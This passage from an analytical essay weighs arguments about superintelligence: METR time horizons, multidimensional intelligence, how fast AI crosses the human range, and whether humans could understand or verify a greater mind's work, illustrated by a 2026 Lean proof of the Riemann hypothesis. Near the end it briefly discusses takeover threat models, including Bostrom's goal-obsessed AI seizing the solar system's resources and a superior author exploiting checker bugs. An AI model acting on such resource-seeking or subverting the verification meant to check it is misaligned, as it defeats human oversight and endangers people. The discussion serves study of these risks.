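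Ord makes a related comparison with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. If a system's success rate reaches 100%, the time between failures becomes infinite, even though the success rate has improved by only a finite amount. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, however long they were. The model might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

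METR's tasks went up to only 16 hours of human work, and it warned against using them to estimate anything longer, so its result for Mythos Preview was a minimum. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) pointed out that the original tasks all came from software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The new test includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report in The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of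 task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that length has grown nearly 700-fold since GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and the working-week figure is second-hand.

At that pace, the horizon would reach a million times GPT-4's in a little over three years. A million times 3.5 minutes is about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work. Such a machine would succeed half the time at a project that would take one expert most of a career. But the million-fold gap would be between that machine and GPT-4, and its ability would still be measured by what one person can do given enough time.

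The trend may also differ outside tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizon greatly overstates how long a task AI can handle in real research. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, he says, and real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's figures on its own use of AI, in which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. His evidence suggests that a multiple found on one kind of work may not carry over to another, though it does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly.

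METR's new results support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests that called for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is difficult when nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good.

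### Many kinds of ability

This uneven profile fits an older objection to placing intelligence on a scale. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He asked how we would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in most other ways. Kelly thought minds differ as symphonies do, in pitch and tempo as well as loudness. He expected AI to produce many new kinds of thinking, each better than ours at some things, but no single system better at everything.

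Combining many abilities into one number requires deciding how much each ability counts. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes ten abilities, including planning, memory and coordination with others, scores each from 0 to 1, and combines them in a weighted geometric mean. The choice of weights can change both which system ranks higher and the ratio between their scores. In an example with only two abilities, one system scores 0.9 for planning and 0.4 for memory, and another scores 0.6 for both. If the abilities count equally, the systems tie at 0.6. If planning counts twice as much as memory, the uneven system scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.6, and if memory counts twice as much as planning, it scores lower, at 0.52 to 0.6.

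But if one system is better than another at everything, it ranks higher however we weight the abilities. "Smarter than humans" therefore has a clear meaning for an AI that is better than us at everything, even if intelligence has a hundred dimensions. This is the best reply to Kelly. Genewein and colleagues accept that a real AI's abilities may be very uneven compared with ours, but an AI that was superhuman at mathematics and poor at judging arguments would not meet their standard for superintelligence.

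Kelly doubted that such a system could exist, citing the engineering rule that no design can be the best at everything. He noted that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. The rule works well when parts compete for limited space or energy, as they do in a squirrel. It is less convincing for software, because a developer can put many specialist programs behind one interface and send each problem to the one that handles it best, and a data centre can use far more power than a brain. It is still unknown whether anyone can build specialists for every kind of judgment, and METR's latest tests suggest that nobody has yet.

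Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of intelligence growing exponentially on any measure. He found exponential growth only in inputs, such as computing power. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential increase in computation, so the levels rise in a straight line. That may have been a fair summary in 2017, but METR's time horizon, which measures what AI can do, has grown exponentially for years. Ord's point about chess applies here too, since counting levels may be like counting Elo points, and a steady climb could be exponential on another scale.

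Even if an AI outperformed humans at every task, that would not tell us how many times more intelligent it was. It might be 10% more accurate than the best doctors at diagnosis, 1,000 times as fast at writing software, and better than any novelist in ways nobody can quantify. Averaging these would again raise the problem of how much weight to give each task. Step 1 of the argument would therefore be easier to defend without its number. A proponent could claim that machines will outdo us at virtually everything, then argue separately about how large the lead would be in each field and how much it would matter there.

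## How far apart are the village idiot and the genius?

Even without a unit for intelligence, we can ask whether human minds are close together compared with other minds. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky used two diagrams to argue that they are. The first shows the everyday scale, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein because the only minds we deal with socially are human. The second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee, and all four are close together at the left.

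The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Yudkowsky considers their brains nearly the same design. He compares any minor genetic differences between them to engine tweaks. The difference between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far greater, and he adds that a chimpanzee could not tell which of the two men was Einstein.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at the Singularity Summit in 2006. He said it seemed wrong, and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read about planet-sized computer brains at twelve, so he expected those at the right-hand end of the line, and he admitted that this was reasoning from fiction. His explanation also doesn't address Hofstadter's objection, because Hofstadter could have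 accepted that such minds are possible and still thought Einstein was a long way from the village idiot.

Bostrom used the picture to predict how quickly AI would advance. In a TED talk quoted in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), he said that AI would need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, but that "a few moments later" it would be beyond Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist. He also made a weaker claim in his book. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he suggested there that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. That could be true even if AI took fifty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

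### Design and achievement

Yudkowsky's essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, where readers soon complained that the line had no stated scale. One pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so judging by shared brain parts would place mice next to Einstein too.

Anna Salamon, later one of Yudkowsky's co-authors, said that the line could represent how much design work it takes to build a mind, or how much the mind can accomplish, such as solving complex problems and inventing technology. In terms of design work, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is obviously much larger than any gap between humans, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. She thought this was less obvious in terms of accomplishment.

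Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales but doubted that they would diverge as much as his readers thought. He also distrusted accomplishment as a measure, because it depends on circumstances. If someone locked one of two identical Einsteins in an asylum and let the other do physics, their accomplishments would differ enormously even though their brains were the same.

This is a fair objection to comparing careers, but people also differ a great deal on the same task under the same conditions. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI develops, cites a round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The group also points out that runners have bodies of nearly identical design, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.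 A small difference in design can therefore go with a large difference in performance.

Another reader of the blog observed that how large the difference looks depends on the task. Chimpanzees recognise objects and find their way around about as well as humans, and mice are not far behind. In language and social life, Einstein and an ordinary person are close together and chimpanzees are well behind both, which fits Yudkowsky's diagram. Hofstadter's objection fits theoretical physics, where Einstein is far ahead of the ordinary person, who does about as well as a chimpanzee or a mouse.

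Neuron counts do not settle how far apart the village idiot and the genius are. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found about 71 million neurons in a mouse's brain and 86 billion in a human's, and estimated 28 billion for a chimpanzee's. The last row of this table compares people whose brains are two standard deviations above and below the average size. The comparison assumes that neuron count varies in proportion to brain size, which has a standard deviation of about 10%.

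| Comparison | Ratio of neurons | Difference in neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee and mouse | About 400 | 28 billion |
| Human and chimpanzee | About 3 | 58 billion |
| Large and small human brains | 1.5 | 34 billion |

Humans are very close together and the mouse is far away if we compare them by ratio, but if we compare them by subtraction, the spread among humans is wider than the whole distance from mouse to chimpanzee. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had the same problem in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), and didn't know which comparison to use. He used the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The chimpanzee's figure is five times the mouse's, while ours is only three times the chimpanzee's, but we are five points above the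 chimpanzee, which is only two points above the mouse.

Neither measure explains Einstein's genius. Brain size predicts IQ only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.3, and Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average man's.

### Apes and young children

Humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which seems a small difference given how much more humans have built. One explanation is that a modest improvement in a brain can have enormous effects, in which case a further improvement might too. Another is that humans are unusually good at learning from each other, so each generation starts with what earlier ones discovered.

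Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared the two explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture or copying a solution.

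The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tests right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests the children got about 74%, and both species of ape about a third. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children tended to copy the method, whereas the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

These results suggest that children begin with little or no advantage over apes in reasoning about objects, and pull ahead because they learn from other people. But human brains keep developing for many years after age two, so adults may have a large advantage in raw ability that the tests could not detect. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tests harder for the apes. And the ability to learn from others is a feature of the brain, so the explanations based on raw ability and social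 learning overlap.

If learning from others accounts for much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, that gap is a poor guide to the one between humans and superintelligence. Humans already have culture, so a better brain could not repeat the gain from first acquiring it. An AI could take in far more of that culture than any person, since developers train language models on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But this argument is about how much an AI can learn, and it doesn't depend on where Einstein falls on a scale of intelligence.

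### How long machines have taken

Bostrom's prediction can be compared with the history of particular tasks. AI Impacts has studied how long machines took to get from a low human level to a high one:

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
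| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The figures for StarCraft and ImageNet come from AI Impacts (2020).

Chess has the most detailed record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program rated about 800 Elo, roughly the level of a human beginner, although the early ratings are unreliable. It ends with Rybka, which reached 2,902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match did not prove that it was the stronger player overall. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish rating list and finds that a program had passed the human level by 2005.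 The best program on that list in 1984 was rated 1,631, so chess programs took about two decades to go from the level of an average player to that of the world champion.

The history of Go seems to support both sides, depending on the starting point. Alexander once cited it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old, but only with an 11-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. But Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were probably already better than beginners by 1987. They then remained at amateur level for almost three decades before they surpassed professionals.

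AI Impacts cautions that most of its cases are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently. Image recognition, the main exception in the table, progressed much faster. Still, the games seriously weaken the argument that, because human brains are similar, AI must go from poor to excellent human performance almost at once.

### Why the similarity of brains is a poor guide

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, offers an explanation for how people with such similar brains can perform so differently. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people differ in how many they carry. If some of these mutations affect the brain, people will also differ in ability. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but we learn little from this about how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve.

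AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives an extreme example of this point. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's. AI passed the level of a dead person years ago, and nobody thought this meant it would soon pass living people.

Alexander accepted that mutations might explain why people vary, but he still found it strange that machines took so long to cross the range of human ability, which looks tiny beside the gap between a person and a mouse. He suggested that our brains may be specialised for other things, so that we play chess very inefficiently. He compared this to a child who has a powerful gaming computer but can run only Minecraft on it, and has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A very good chess player may have found a way to use more of the brain's power. This would explain why people vary so widely at chess, but they also vary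 widely at driving, which relies on seeing and moving, and our brains should be good at both.

He also considered whether Hofstadter was right. Suppose that mice score 10 on some scale of animal intelligence, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human is then well above every chimpanzee, yet most of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein. An AI improving at a steady rate would spend most of its time in the human range. But Alexander worried that if evolution raised intelligence so far in such a short time, it may be easy to raise it further once the basic design works, just as it is easy to make a bigger hydrogen bomb once someone has invented the first.

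A reader of his essay suggested a simpler reason for the slow progress in chess. Early programs examined all possible sequences of moves to a certain depth. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking one move further takes about 30 times as much computation. If computing power doubles every two years, a 30-fold increase takes nearly ten years. Programmers found ways to skip many sequences, but exponential growth in computing power still produced only steady gains in depth. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering, and it passed the professionals quickly. On this account, the time AI takes to cross the human range depends mainly on its method and on how fast its resources grow, neither of which depends on how similar human brains are.

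### The record since 2025

Recent scores have risen much faster than chess ratings did. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers.

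Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen similarly. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best models of early 2025 scored about 3%, and the best score has since reached 95%. The average person in the designers' trials scored about 60%, so on this test AI went from far below a typical person to far above one in less than two years.

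Almost everyone would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, including the village idiot, the average person and probably most people with a degree in mathematics. A model could improve from the level of a child to that of a good graduate student without solving a single problem. The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore took place almost entirely above the level of ordinary people. It shows how fast AI moved among the experts, but not how fast it crossed the whole human range, which is the station in Bostrom's train metaphor.

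A test can also cover a fairly narrow band of ability. If ARC-AGI-2 were a chess opponent of fixed strength, a player who went from winning 3% of the games to winning 95% would have gained about 1,100 Elo points, only a little over half the distance from a beginner to a world champion. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006, so the same gain would have taken them about 26 years. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that recent AI progress is fast by the standards of chess, even though going from 3% to 95% on one test need not cover the whole human range.

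For mathematics, we can piece together a longer stretch of that range. In 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system for primary-school word problems solved 55% of a sample, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems. Five years later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. Five years is far longer than a few moments, but about a tenth of the time chess took.

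A model that solves research problems may still do worse than an ordinary person at easier tasks. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that outperforms people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary school problems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broader ability. That assumption is often reasonable for people, because anyone who can do research in mathematics can almost certainly follow simple instructions and plan a day's work.

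This unevenness makes it hard to say whether AI has entered the human range. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* says that AI is still below the village idiot overall, once one counts its ability to act on its own, but could leap far past Einstein before we realised what had happened. On that view, the rapid crossing is still to come, and no score on a mathematics test could be evidence for or against it.

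### Room above the best human

The claim that there is a lot of room above Einstein on the scale has better support, at least for some tasks. By July 2020 the strongest chess program had a rating of 3,558, while the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Programs and people mostly play in separate competitions, so their ratings are only roughly comparable, but a lead of 676 points would mean odds of about 49 to 1 in the program's favor. AI Impacts knew of no upper limit to how well a machine could play.

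It is uncertain whether other fields have as much room. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought in 2015 that AI might one day hit a wall because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. This could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. If AI does hit this wall, we might get computers that are as smart as we are, with quick access to much more knowledge. Chess shows that any such wall is not always at the human level, but it cannot show where the wall is in physics or politics.

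Only Bostrom's weaker version of the comparison holds up, that the best human minds are probably not close to the best possible minds. It gives no reason to expect AI to cross the human range in moments. The argument for a fast crossing would be stronger if it relied on the pace of progress in each kind of work instead of on comparisons between brains. Progress has recently been very fast in mathematics but, on METR's tests, much less impressive in work that calls for judgment.

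## Would a far greater mind be beyond our understanding?

Minds far greater than the best human ones may be possible, but it does not follow that we could make no sense of them. The best-known argument that we could not is the staircase in Tim Urban's Wait But Why essay, which ranks species by intelligence, with chimpanzees a little below humans. Urban says a chimpanzee can become familiar with people and skyscrapers but can never grasp that people built the skyscrapers, because in its world anything that big is part of nature. Making its brain run thousands of times faster would not help. He argues that a machine two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, so we could not understand what it did even if it tried to explain. A machine near the top of the staircase would be to us as we are to ants, and he expects a superintelligence to be far above that.

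The argument combines three claims: that we could not predict what such a mind would do, that we could not understand its results, and that we could not check them. One can be true without the others. For example, a patient who does not know how an antibiotic works can still notice that the fever has gone. The comparison with a chimpanzee is also awkward, because a chimpanzee has no language in which anyone could explain construction to it. We have language, writing and mathematics, and a machine that had learned from our books would have them too.

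### Predicting what it would do

Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for our uncertainty about what a smarter mind will do. He named it after Vinge, who had found that he could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. In chess, for example, someone who could always predict a champion's moves could play those moves and be as good as the champion. A weaker player must therefore be unsure of at least some of the champion's moves.

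But in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that we can still be confident about the result. If Kasparov plays an amateur, we expect Kasparov to win, although we cannot say how. Even if an observer could guess each of his moves with 90% accuracy, the chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game would be 0.9 to the power 40, or about 1.5%, while the chance that Kasparov wins would be close to 100%.

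This confidence depends on what we know about Kasparov and chess. We know he is trying to win, and we know from his earlier games how strong he is. Chess also leaves a lot of room for skill. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, any careful adult can force a draw, so even the greatest possible mind could do no better than draw against one.

The strength of a new AI may be the hardest thing to know about it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The mathematician Terence Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that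 anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof was around 2035, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers. These forecasters were relying on months-old information about how strong AI was, and a mathematician working with an AI announced a proof on 20 November 2026.

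### Whether it could explain itself to us

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no explanation is permanently beyond us. He starts from a basic result in computer science, that a computer with a small set of simple operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A laptop with enough memory could do everything a supercomputer does, only more slowly. People are universal in a similar sense, in his view, because we can invent and criticise new explanations, and so can in principle arrive at any explanation there is. A greater mind could have more speed and memory, but we can add to our own with paper and computers.

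If he is right, the staircase is misleading because humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and there is no second one above us. We could then learn nothing about the gap between humans and a superintelligence from the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

The step from computing to understanding is the doubtful one. A clerk could carry out a program by hand, one instruction at a time, without knowing what it was for. Deutsch's defenders can answer that understanding is more than carrying out instructions, and that people can break a hard idea into parts, name the parts and then think with the names, as mathematics students routinely do.

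There is also the practical objection that universality assumes unlimited time and memory, which people don't have. We can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. Notes can store the rest, but someone still has to see how it all fits together. An explanation that takes 200 years to read is understandable in Deutsch's sense, but nobody will live long enough to finish it. Even a shorter one may take too long to understand if the machine has to act within the hour. Deutsch's argument makes it less likely that some truths are permanently beyond our understanding, but even if none are, a superintelligence could know a great deal that we lack the time or memory to understand.

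Experiments can partly show how much people can learn from a superhuman machine. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal activity for concepts, meaning patterns associated with its choice of one line of play over another. They kept only concepts that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

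Four leading grandmasters each tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's play in those positions, then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Nobody had explained the concepts to them in words, so they had learned from the moves alone.

The study is small. Each player saw only about a dozen positions at each stage, so the smallest gain was roughly one extra correct answer. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that a weaker program could not learn, which may well be the hardest for people. The result is still some evidence against Urban, because he claims that teaching across such a gap would be hopeless, and AlphaZero is well above any human at chess. It doesn't show how much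 of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn, or whether anyone but a grandmaster could learn the rest.

### Checking its answers

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 30 plausible moves at each one. That makes 30 to the power 20, or about 3.5 × 10^29, possible chains of steps. Someone searching for the proof has to find a chain that works, using whatever insight they have, while someone checking it only has to confirm 20 steps.

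A computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, usually Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of Lean's code, called the kernel, tests each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check whether a business's accounts balance without understanding the business.

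Mathematicians needed this kind of help before AI could write proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check the proof by computer. In 2020, the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his proofs because no one else knew the field well enough to do it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*.

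OpenAI's mathematical release of 6 October 2026 left many results for people to check, because only some came with a machine check. The company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 of the resulting manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some contain claimed solutions to questions that had been open for decades. By late November, about 42% of the main results had machine-checkable proofs, written in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, more than 200 of them still depended on human readers.

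OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Checking such a proof by hand takes an expert in the subject, and the model can write proofs much faster than experts can read them. So people may be able to check any one result but not all of them.

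### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis announced on 20 November came with a machine check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper that people could read. A day later, the communities for Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a statement in which they express "full confidence" in it.

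Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the theorem is stated correctly, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that theorem, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Xataka answers each one. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where it takes one line, and Alpöge had not written it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and a separate tool confirmed that it proved that statement. Every version of the kernel they tried accepted the proof.

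The last question matters most if the author may be cleverer than the checkers, because such an author might find a bug that nobody else knows about. The checkers therefore worked on an inert copy of the proof, which isolated them from any malicious code in the original files. Mint reports that two of the checking programs also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Sutherland rebuilt the whole project on a machine with no network connection and got an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes.

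By early December, the proof had passed every machine check, but the usual human review had barely begun. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, and Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version.

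Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof without AI. The draft is about 940 pages long, and he says that it is far from ready and has a number of problems. People can read it, unlike Alpöge's proof, but only Alpöge's is known to be right.

This is a serious problem for the claim that we could not check the work of a greater mind. Lean's kernel has no mathematical insight, yet it could have rejected Claude and Alpöge's proof at any line. But the method needs a precise statement of what would count as success. For the Riemann hypothesis, people who understood the problem wrote that statement in advance, in one line. Nobody can write an equally precise statement for "this economic policy will make people better off" or "this new AI is safe". A proof also doesn't show how someone obtained it. OpenAI says that a single AI agent produced nearly every one of its papers in response to one prompt,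 and Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### From a correct proof to an understood one

Many mathematicians accepted that the proof was correct but were still dissatisfied. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao saying "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, and compares the situation to using a calculator without knowing how addition works. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge himself admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics in it. Business Today reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, went further, saying the proof came with the help of "an alien mind that we don’t understand".

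Urban's staircase seems to fit this reaction, but the proof may be unreadable partly because nobody tried to make it readable. Alpöge said that he had not limited its length and that most of it was probably unnecessary. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which would take over 16 years to read at ten pages a day.

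Proofs by people are easier to follow for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. Mathematicians usually spend months or years on failed attempts, learn which steps are important and which are technical details, and write with this in mind. A proof that arrives only as code lacks this surrounding knowledge. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

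Mathematicians have begun to make the proofs easier to understand. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages. Superinteressante reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could give the argument in half a page. The full proof may be getting simpler too. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that the note sets out the central logic of the proof and draws on a simplification and a guide that other people had already written. Experts will need more than a few days to decide how much of the proof the note explains, but Urban's comparison with chimpanzees would not lead us to expect a six-page explanation within two weeks.

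The ideas were also partly familiar. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of the mathematician Stepanov's argument about a similar problem, with functions in place of whole numbers. Alpöge chose the approach and the setting. Claude then made suggestions that astonished him, including technical ones that he, unlike a chimpanzee looking at a skyscraper, could appreciate once he saw them.

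But Claude is not a superintelligence. It helped solve one extremely hard problem in a subject where every step can be written down, and a mind far above it might produce ideas that nobody could shorten. The evidence so far concerns machines ahead of people in a single field, such as chess or mathematics, where people have often worked out afterwards at least some of what the machine found.

### Does the argument contradict itself?

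In the Wait But Why essay, Urban insists that nobody can know how a superintelligence will behave or how it will affect us. A few paragraphs later, he says it will probably lead the human race to extinction or immortality. These claims conflict, because if we know nothing about what such a mind would do, we have no reason to expect utopia, catastrophe or anything else. Vinge was more consistent, since he thought the new era would not fit our ideas of good and evil.

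Complete ignorance does not justify fifty-fifty odds on utopia and catastrophe, because the odds depend entirely on how we list the outcomes. If we list only those two, each seems to get a half. If we add "something in between", each gets a third, and if we then divide the middle into ten kinds of society, utopia and catastrophe get a twelfth each. But ignorance should not reassure us either, since it gives us no more reason to expect a moderate result than an extreme one.

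Yudkowsky noticed the problem years before Urban wrote. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he separated the idea that we cannot see past the arrival of greater minds from the idea of an intelligence explosion, and complained that people kept mixing the two although their stronger versions conflict. His answer is that we cannot predict a stronger chess player's moves, but we can predict that they will tend to lead to a win. Proponents likewise think we can predict some general tendencies of a superintelligence, such as seeking resources under almost any goal, without knowing what it would do with them.

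We could know other things about a far greater mind. Genewein and colleagues are certain that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and they regard the theoretical limit of machine intelligence as well understood, although no computer could reach it. Mathematicians can prove things about AIXI, the ideal agent that Legg and Hutter described, without being able to think its thoughts.

This reply frees the argument from contradiction, but the predictions it allows depend on disputable assumptions. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal was to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, and which turned the solar system into computing material to do so. He could describe this without knowing anything about the eventual proof because he was reasoning from the goal, not the mathematics. When a real AI, Claude, helped to prove the hypothesis, it did so in six weeks, and nothing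 like this happened. That is only weak evidence against Bostrom, because he had in mind a superintelligence with a single goal and nobody able to restrain it, while Claude was working with a mathematician who chose the approach. But the contrast shows how much the prediction depends on the machine's goals and abilities.

A proponent therefore has to give up the claim that we can know nothing about a superintelligence. The chess comparison supports a weaker claim, that a far greater mind would probably get what it wanted wherever skill decides the result. To say anything about our future, we would also need to know what it wanted and how often greater skill decides the result, as it does in chess but not in noughts and crosses between competent players.

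## What can a mind work out by thought alone?

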